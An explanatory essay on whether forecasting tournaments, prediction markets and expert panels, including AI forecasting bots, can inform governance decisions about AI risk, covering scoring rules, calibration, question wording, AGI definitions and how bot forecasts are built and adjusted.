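# Can forecasting tournaments with AI participants inform governance decisions about AI risk?

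## Tournaments, markets, expert panels and how forecasts are scored

Judgemental forecasting means giving a numerical probability for a future event, such as a 30% chance that a parliament passes a certain law by the end of next year, and later checking it against what happened. Researchers and companies collect these probabilities in three main ways. In a forecasting tournament, participants submit probabilities and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so observers can read the price, with care, as a probability. In an expert panel, a chosen group of specialists answers survey questions about the future, sometimes every month. AI systems now enter tournaments and trade on markets alongside people, and many of the questions are about how capable AI will become, how soon, and what harm it may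 do.

Governments and AI companies have to decide what to do about that harm, such as whether to restrict a model's release, require a safeguard before anyone can use it, or fund a defence against misuse. Advice on decisions this important has usually been given in words, which can be read in different ways. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly thought this meant better odds. Vague wording also protects advisers afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so no outcome can show it to be wrong.

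### Where tournaments came from

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, published the first large study of geopolitical forecasts in 2005. He had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues say the study measured how experts usually perform and left open how well they could do if they tried, because it had no public winners and losers and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. They therefore don't treat it as proof that experts cannot predict, though people often cite it that way.

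The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, tested that in a contest among five university teams from 2011 to 2015. The questions ranged from oil prices to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Each team chose how to recruit and train its forecasters and combine their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock and Mellers's team, won every year, with thousands of volunteers who made over a million forecasts on some 500 events. Its best method did 40% better than the other teams and 60% better than the control, which was the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone.

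Tetlock and colleagues estimated that recruitment, training in probabilistic reasoning and teamwork each gave an advantage of roughly 10%. The formula for combining many forecasts into one added another 35% over simple averaging. It turned each probability into odds, took their geometric mean and raised the result to a power. A power above 1 pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. With a power of 2, for example, a group that agrees on 70% ends up at 84%. This adjustment can make sense because each member may hold a different part of the evidence, in which case the average understates what the group knows collectively.

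At the end of each year the project also named its most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams. They stayed accurate year after year, although some experts the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average, as lucky winners do. In the second year their averaged forecasts beat the targets that IARPA had set for the fourth. When IARPA (2017) released the data, it highlighted the finding that an average of the historically best forecasters outperforms individuals. Good Judgment Inc., which maintains the list of superforecasters, has since added top performers from its public website. The original superforecasters' record comes from geopolitical questions that the organisers could settle during the contest, which are quite different from the question of whether an AI system will cause a disaster in 2040.

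### Who forecasts, and for what reward

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast the answers to thousands of questions. The median of the current forecasts on each question is its "community prediction". Metaculus tournaments pay prizes in proportion to the square of a participant's total score, which favours people who answer every question and answer early. Many tournaments hide the community prediction at the start because it beats most individuals, so entrants could do well by copying it. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes the site's series for bots, which are AI systems that forecast each question without human help. Developers enter their bots to compete for $175,000 a year. Metaculus hires a group of top human forecasters, the Pros, to answer some of the same questions as a benchmark.

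The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the test issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and counts of riots, and the other half come from forecasting sites and markets. Superforecasters and members of the public have answered questions in earlier rounds, and their forecasts serve as the human comparison.

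Traders on a prediction market are rewarded with profit. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and if enough traders agree, their buying will push the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi, the most important exchanges for AI questions, both trade yes-or-no contracts of this kind, according to the comparison site Odds Reference. Traders do not have to show a track record or give reasons. Even so, in the IARPA contest, markets raised accuracy by about as much as teams of forecasters who talked to each other. However, the reliability of a price depends on having enough money behind it, and on AI questions there is often too little.

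Expert panels begin with the choice of forecasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which was half panel and half tournament, had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to a summary by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. From June to October, they worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the human future in general. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that debated the questions and wrote up the best arguments for high and low answers. The organisers hoped that debate would bring the two groups closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

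The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute began in June 2025, is larger and repeats its surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts drawn from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy institutes. The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. A group of superforecasters and a large sample of the American public answer the same questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, with 97 in policy and 57 to 63 in each of the other fields, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute plans to run the panel for at least three years, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the eighth survey began to repeat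 questions from the first.

Expert panels have two weaknesses that are less severe in markets. First, people who agree to join may differ from those who decline, and fewer than a tenth of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists and found that their main conclusions held, though reweighting can correct only for recorded traits. Second, respondents who lose nothing by being wrong may use a survey to express a preference, for instance by giving an alarming number in the hope that an official reads it. LEAP therefore ties part of its pay to accuracy, which works for questions about next year but much less well for questions about 2040.

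### Two ways of keeping score

Resolution is the ruling on how a question turned out, made by criteria fixed in advance. The simplest common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25. Forecasters are judged on their average score over many questions.

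Published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same formula. Some authors add the squared error for the event happening to the squared error for it not happening, which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. The two versions are easy to mix up. For a 60% forecast that Syria's president would stay in office, Mellers and colleagues write out the doubled sum, which comes to 0.32 if he stays, but give the result as 0.16.

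A scoring rule should also give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Scoring them by the probability they gave to the actual outcome fails this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where the honest forecast of about 17% earns 0.72 on average but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80. Statisticians call a rule proper if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. The Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The stated forecast affects only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, only when *p* equals *q*.

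Metaculus uses a different proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its "peer score" is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the other forecasters' log scores on the same question, multiplied by 100. For example, one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and the only other forecaster gives it 80%. If the event happens, the first scores 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13, and the second scores about +13. If it does not, the first scores 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about +41, and the second about −41. Over many such questions, the 70% forecaster scores higher if the events happen less than about 75% of the time. The result of a single question is weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

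| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log score × 100, happens | Log score × 100, does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −69 | −69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −36 | −120 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −22 | −161 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −1 | −461 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.1 | −691 |

The bottom two rows matter for AI risk. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), although the first thought it ten times as likely. Their log scores differ by 230 points. One reason Metaculus gives for using log scores is its interest in rare, consequential events. However, one confident miss can wipe out the gains from hundreds of good forecasts under log scoring. Metaculus limits the damage by refusing yes-or-no forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so a participant who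 believes a risk is one in 10,000 cannot enter that forecast.

Timing affects a comparison of forecasters as much as the scoring formula does. Metaculus normally averages a score over the whole life of a question. To compare bots with Pros, however, it uses a head-to-head score, where zero means equal, and counts only the forecasts standing at one fixed moment. Otherwise, the later forecaster would have the advantage of more news. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting services side by side. One service's forecasts date from June 16, and the Metaculus figures date from August 11. The group warns readers about this mismatch, which matters when judging which source is better.

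### Calibration and its limits

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about 70% of the time when the forecaster gives them a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Officials who rely on a forecast need it to be calibrated, since otherwise "5%" might mean one in twenty or one in four. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were well calibrated, and Tetlock and colleagues compare their low overconfidence to that of weather forecasters.

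A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a regulator decide where to look. Suppose a regulator asks about 100 possible AI incidents, of which 10 will happen. One forecaster knows only that about a tenth of such incidents happen, so she gives each a 10% probability. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.09, but they don't separate the likelier incidents from the rest. A second forecaster gives 40% to 20 of the incidents, of which 8 happen, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which 2 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he has a lower (better) Brier score of 0.0675, and the regulator can use his forecasts to pick out the 20 incidents that deserve attention. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for this ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

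The example also shows that a score means little without a comparison. The first forecaster's 0.09 is far better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and anyone who answers 10% to every question is on the right side of 50% nine times out of ten. The Good Judgment Project's much-quoted figure of 86% on the right side is impressive mainly because a control group answered the same questions and did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual superforecasters and experts in the XPT failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the resolved questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by estimating how hard each question was and giving less credit for easy ones.

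### What a probability leaves out

Suppose a well-calibrated, informative forecast puts the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack next year at 5%. An official considering whether to delay a model's release still has to know how much damage the attack would do, what losses the delay would cause, and how much the delay would reduce the chance of an attack. If attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, the delay may hardly reduce it, even if the chance is higher than 5%. Someone also has to judge who should bear which risks, and scoring rules cannot help with that judgment.

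Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The criticism is notable because Tetlock did much to establish the method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of how well machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and markets each do, so that policymakers know whose longer-range forecasts to weight more heavily. The proposal assumes that accuracy over the next year or so makes accuracy over the century more likely. So far the XPT gives that assumption no support. On the 38 questions that had resolved, the Forecasting Research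 Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks.

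## Turning AI risk into questions that can be settled

Many people could agree that "AI agents will cause a serious incident next year", but nobody could score the claim, because its supporters may have different events in mind and almost any year will contain something that lets them say they were right. To make it a forecasting question, someone has to add a threshold, a deadline, a source and rules for awkward cases. Each addition makes the question easier to settle but takes it further from the original worry.

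### Building a question step by step

The word "serious" needs a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports LEAP's ninth survey, sets the threshold for a major AI-driven harm event at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Under that rule, an attack on a hospital network that kills 40 people does not count, and neither do a thousand separate frauds that cost $100 million each.

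*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, used a different threshold for catastrophe. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". The financial threshold is about the same as LEAP's, but the death threshold is 20,000 times higher. Despite this stricter definition, Noetel's experts gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities alone within five years, while the LEAP experts' median answers imply roughly 16% for any event over the lower threshold by 2031. The two studies asked different people in different ways, which may explain some of the gap. The phrase about intangible impacts may also explain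 some of it, since it has no number attached and respondents could interpret it in many ways.

A very high threshold can also hide what forecasters believe. LEAP's organisers asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. Some forecasters thought this unlikely because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. An official could easily read their low probabilities as confidence that AI is safe, when they partly reflect confidence that governments will react once smaller disasters have killed people.

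The next step is to replace "next year" with a date, such as 31 December 2027. An attack two days after that date would count as a "no". Investigators may need a year or more to establish what went wrong, so the question writer also has to decide whether the deadline applies to the event or to the investigators' finding.

"Cause" is harder to define. LEAP's forecasters most often expected major harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, where failures usually have both human and software causes. If an AI agent writes faulty code, an engineer approves it, and a power grid fails, forecasters can disagree about whether the agent caused the failure. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events can therefore give different probabilities.

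Someone must then decide which source will settle the question. For cybercrime, LEAP's organisers chose the losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. This makes the question easy to settle, but the total would rise if victims became more willing to report crimes, even if criminals stole no more.

With these additions, the vague claim might become: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI agent take an action that no human approved and that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, according to a government investigation published by the end of 2028?" The writer still has to say whether military systems count and what happens if two agencies disagree. People can now score forecasts on this question, but it misses every incident that governments keep secret or never investigate.

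AI systems can do much of this drafting. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents news articles and company forecasts as starting points. The agents proposed rough questions, other agents added exact criteria, and others rejected any that looked ambiguous, poor or hard to resolve. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 passed. An expert checked 100 of these and found three that should be annulled for missing data, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the permitted sources did not publish the figures. The team estimates an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, but with only three cases the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The questions also closed within about three months and mostly concerned topics such as regulation, markets,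 courts and diplomacy, where official sources are easier to find than for an AI accident.

AI agents also ruled on the outcomes, and made four mistakes in the 100 questions that were checked. They gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two questions that should have been annulled. This error rate is tolerable for comparing forecasters on questions where about 30% of the answers are "yes", but it would be a serious problem for rare disasters. If 10 of 1,000 possible incidents happen and the agents get 2% of all outcomes wrong, they will make about 20 false rulings, twice the number of real incidents.

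The format of the answer can matter as much as the question. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they had to answer in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. A researcher at the institute describes this as a difficulty in measuring very low probabilities, separate from the ordinary effects of wording. Either way, an official who sees only one of these numbers can't easily tell how much the answer format affected it.

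### Competing definitions of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do most of what people can do. Forecasters need a more exact definition, and the best-known forecasts use different tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is one of two long-running questions about AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. The other omits the word "weakly" and has harder criteria. Both include a Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

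| | LEAP (2026) | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required ability | Beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Passes several tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, along with tests of knowledge and programming |
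| Physical work | None | None | Assembles a model car |
| Availability | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Publicly announced, no cost limit | Publicly announced, no cost limit |
| Who or what settles it | More than half of LEAP's panellists agree | Results on the tests | Results on the tests |

These differences can move a forecast by years. In late October 2025, Metaculus showed forecast dates of October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. Each question had between 1,700 and 1,800 forecasters on the same site, so most of the gap presumably comes from the different criteria.

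LEAP's date differs even more from both because it is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that a majority of panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it happens at all, and the median answer was 2050. Someone with both beliefs would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%, and a 50% chance only by around 2057, interpolating between the experts' published dates. LEAP's 2050 and a Metaculus date are therefore different kinds of estimate, and they refer to different AI systems.

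Each definition can also fail in its own way. LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years after AI had transformed the rest of the economy. The weak Metaculus question could stay open because nobody has run an old video game under the required conditions. Even dates based on identical criteria are not necessarily comparable. Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the harder Metaculus criteria and shows an "expected" year of 2036, which is an average that a few very late dates can raise, whereas Metaculus displays a median.

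Even the institute's announcement describes AGI in two ways. The main text uses the definition in the table, while a footnote refers to the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best human at "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks. The footnote requires beating the best human rather than the 90th percentile, which is harder, but it also allows exceptions that the table's "every occupation" rules out.

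### Asking panellists to predict the panel

No official body certifies that AGI exists, so letting the panel vote provides a way to settle the question. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will vote, and nobody knows who would be on it in 2050.

An earlier LEAP question caused a public dispute over this. In 2025 the institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of that scenario happening.

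Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, and one showed how much the two could differ. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. She should forecast a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under the same assumptions, a panellist who forecasts a 23% share would believe that rapid progress is only about 4% likely.

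Nobody can convert the shares back into probabilities without knowing how much each person trusts the panel. An answer of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and that everyone will recognise it, or from someone who expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens. Panellists also may not have made this calculation at all. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

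The institute's researchers accepted the correction, and by early December 2025 they had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. They defended asking experts to predict votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The institute could not score a direct question, but it can count votes and reward those who predicted them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said that a stubborn expert who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully forecast his colleagues' answers. The researchers added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The critic agreed that the error did not undermine the report as a whole, but noted that few of its 18 questions dealt with AI progress so broadly.

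Critics also objected that respondents had no option below the slow scenario, in which AI can already do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The institute replied that "best match" covered respondents who expected less, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The critics were worried about anchoring, the tendency of respondents to start from whatever the survey shows them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists anchoring among the limits of expert surveys.

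The critic proposed asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, without scoring their answers, and then adding a scored question about the panel. This seems the better design, though it would lengthen an already long survey. In its 2026 AGI question, the institute asked for the probability that a majority will agree. This is a partial improvement because the answer is a probability, but it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel's judgement.

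### The order that did not count

In its ninth survey, the institute asked LEAP's panellists when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, and two days later the US government cut off access to two of the most advanced models on the market.

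Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government used export-control powers to order the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those inside the US and those on its own staff. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

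Many readers would describe this as a government restricting an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that it did not meet the criterion, because the question was about restricting a release and the models had already been released.

Other wordings would also have been hard to resolve. The government cited national security, and its letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. That sounds like a safety ground, but if the question required one, a strict judge might want the government itself to state it. A question about a government "shutting down" a model would have been just as hard to judge. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. It covered foreign nationals, and the company cut off everyone else.

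The institute was right to keep to its wording. Some panellists had given late dates, arguing that governments usually regulate how companies deploy and use a product and seldom intervene before its release. The June order fitted their reasoning well, and counting it as a "yes" would have penalised them for it. But an official who had read "50% by 2030" as the chance of any government action against a leading model would have been badly misled within days. A second question about any order cutting off public access, before or after release, would have shown how much the forecast depended on the word "release".

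### When no outcome will arrive in time

Careful wording does not help if the answer comes too late for anyone to be rewarded. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. The forecaster is paid only if the firm survives, so the most profitable answer is zero, whatever the real risk. A prize for predicting a global catastrophe creates the same incentive to understate the risk.

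*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts instead. The organiser divides forecasters with strong track records into two teams and penalises each person by the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. If that median is 4%, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 5% and 0.0036 for a forecast of 10%. People who expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly should do best by trying to find the truth themselves.

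That expectation is essential, as the paper's example of three forecasters shows. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the research, the others can match that person's answer only by doing it too, provided they all expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

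That last condition looks doubtful for AI risk. Experts and superforecasters in the XPT still disagreed widely after months of debate, so the result could depend largely on who is chosen as the other team. A forecaster paid for matching superforecasters would have reason to give a lower risk estimate than one paid for matching AI experts.

The main experimental evidence comes from much easier questions. In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. They randomly assigned participants to ordinary scoring against the outcome, reciprocal scoring, or a prize draw that ignored accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median results were −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the prize draw. The difference between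 the two scoring methods could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, participants under reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than those under ordinary scoring, and the difference was statistically significant.

Lehmann notes that the experiment did not quite test the proposed method. The participants predicted the answers of a panel of superforecasters rather than each other's. They had good reason to regard the panel as close to the truth, so they had a stronger motive for honesty than two equally matched teams would have. A second study, on the effects of COVID-19 policies, did use two teams of experienced forecasters, and the teams' medians were fairly similar. Nobody could observe the true effects, so this agreement did not show that the teams were right.

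Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using information that only they have. A forecaster who finds an important untranslated article might ignore it because the other team will not have seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that a large team is unlikely to miss the article. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reasoning works for public information that team members share freely, but not for what an AI company's employee knows about an unreleased model and has promised to keep secret, which may be the information a regulator most needs.

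Participants may also learn to cheat. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a related method, in which players earned money when their reports agreed. Over repeated rounds, they began to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people on a flat fee were more truthful. This game was unusually easy to exploit. Karger and colleagues propose anonymous teams and closer monitoring as safeguards. After reviewing more than 25 methods of this kind, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for policy. Teams of AI forecasters might not need to collude, since their agreement may come from their shared design. When Bosse and colleagues used three copies of one model to settle questions, the two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other less often than with the third.

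The other approach is to ask about events that will happen soon and bear on the distant risk. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if they improved only for events one to five years ahead. Some of these questions can be settled very quickly. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the length of software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The groups' medians were between three and four hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. That gave the organisers useful early feedback on the panel's sense of AI progress, but skill at software tasks is only indirectly related to harm, and people disagree about how the two are connected.

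For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical, to find questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The two sides' estimates of that risk began about 20 percentage points apart. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one point.

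## How an AI system produces a forecast

In spring 2026, Metaculus asked competing bots whether Anthropic would be a designated "supply chain risk" on May 1. The US government gives this label to suppliers it considers a security threat. An ordinary chatbot can answer the question with a percentage, but the best bots do more work. A scaffold, the program around the language model, runs the model's searches, repeated forecasts and final adjustments. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) says that using such a system is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive.

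Metaculus runs some very simple bots of its own for comparison. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, these bots generally search the news once, put what they find into a prompt of about 30 lines, get five forecasts from the model and submit an aggregate. In the prompt, Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also instructs the model to give extra weight to the status quo.

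More elaborate systems add steps before and after the model's forecast. Two makers have published outlines of their systems. The system from the company Cassi has ranked near the top of ForecastBench, and GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament. GreeneiBot2's code is not public, and Metaculus relays its maker's description without endorsing it as an explanation of the bot's success.

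### Finding the evidence

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes how Cassi's system begins by breaking the question into sub-questions and search queries. For the Anthropic question, the sub-questions might include whether an agency has already made the designation, whether a court could suspend it before May, and how often agencies withdraw such designations. The system then retrieves articles through a search service and filters them for relevance and recency. Recency matters because an article written the day before a court ruling could be highly relevant but out of date.

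GreeneiBot2 runs several research processes at once, using a news service and several AI search tools. It also opens the links in the question's resolution criteria, takes screenshots and has a model read them. This is sensible because the source named there settles the question, even if newspapers describe the event differently.

Some bots also choose a method to suit the question. *Classification and Method Selection* describes a bot that sorts questions into four types: events with a clear record of similar cases, quantities with a past trend, events that require several conditions, and events without precedent. Many of the AI accidents that worry governments would be in the last group.

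For the first group, the system can estimate a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Suppose it found 20 comparable designations, and agencies or courts had lifted three of them within the same length of time. The base rate for a designation staying in force would be 85%, and news of a promising lawsuit might lower the forecast to 75%. One developer quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* gives the model a base rate before any news and limits how far the forecast can move from it. This protects against overreaction to headlines, but a different choice of comparable cases could have produced a base rate of 50% instead of 85%.

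### Combining several runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so most developers run it several times or use several models. In the version Bastani and colleagues describe, Cassi used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, and had another model read their reasoning and produce the final forecast. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise uses a supervising model to reconcile forecasts that differ. xAI took a much simpler approach with its own model, Grok 4.20, giving it standard search and programming tools and averaging eight of its forecasts. At the time, xAI's system was tied with Cassi on ForecastBench.

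The method of combining forecasts can change the result considerably when one run is overconfident. If three runs give 70%, 80% and 99%, their median is 80% and their simple average is 83%. Some developers instead average the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. That gives 91%, because 99% is much farther from 80% in log-odds than 70% is.

Repeating a forecast reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake that every run shares. One developer told Metaculus that a bot had made the same "very silly assumption" about the resolution criteria in all of its nearly independent forecasts, so any close agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

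When Cassi's forecast on a question from a prediction platform differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but the reviewed forecast is no longer independent of the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to markets will move whenever they move, even if traders are overreacting. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but ForecastBench results give some support to the suspicion that AI systems add little to the market prices they see. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An official who reads a market price and then an AI forecast adjusted towards it may count the same evidence twice.

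### Recalibration and caps

If a system's past forecasts were too cautious or too confident, its developers can correct new ones with a formula called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The developers choose the values of *a* and *b* that give the best scores on questions that have already resolved. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.39. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the log-odds rise to about 2.08, which is equivalent to odds of 8 to 1 and a probability of about 89%. When *b* is zero, this is the same adjustment the Good Judgment Project made by raising the odds to a power. A value of *a* below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a negative *b* lowers all of them, which helps if the system's forecasts have been too high.

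Metaculus found that recalibrating bots' forecasts with Platt scaling improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. For a rough comparison, Bastani and colleagues report that the best models' scores on ForecastBench improved by 0.015 in a year, though on different questions. Cassi does not recalibrate because it finds that current models are already broadly well calibrated.

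The formula has a large effect on small probabilities. With a multiplier of 1.5, a forecast of 1% becomes about 0.1%. That may be right if the system has exaggerated small risks in the past, but developers have few resolved questions about disasters to check this. An official who sees only the final 0.1% cannot tell that the model's own answer was ten times higher.

Many developers also restrict forecasts to a range, such as 3% to 97%, to limit the penalty for a confident mistake. A bot restricted to that range would report a one-in-1,000 risk as 3%, which is 30 times too high. Anyone using these forecasts for rare AI risks should ask for the forecast before and after each adjustment.

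### What goes with a good score

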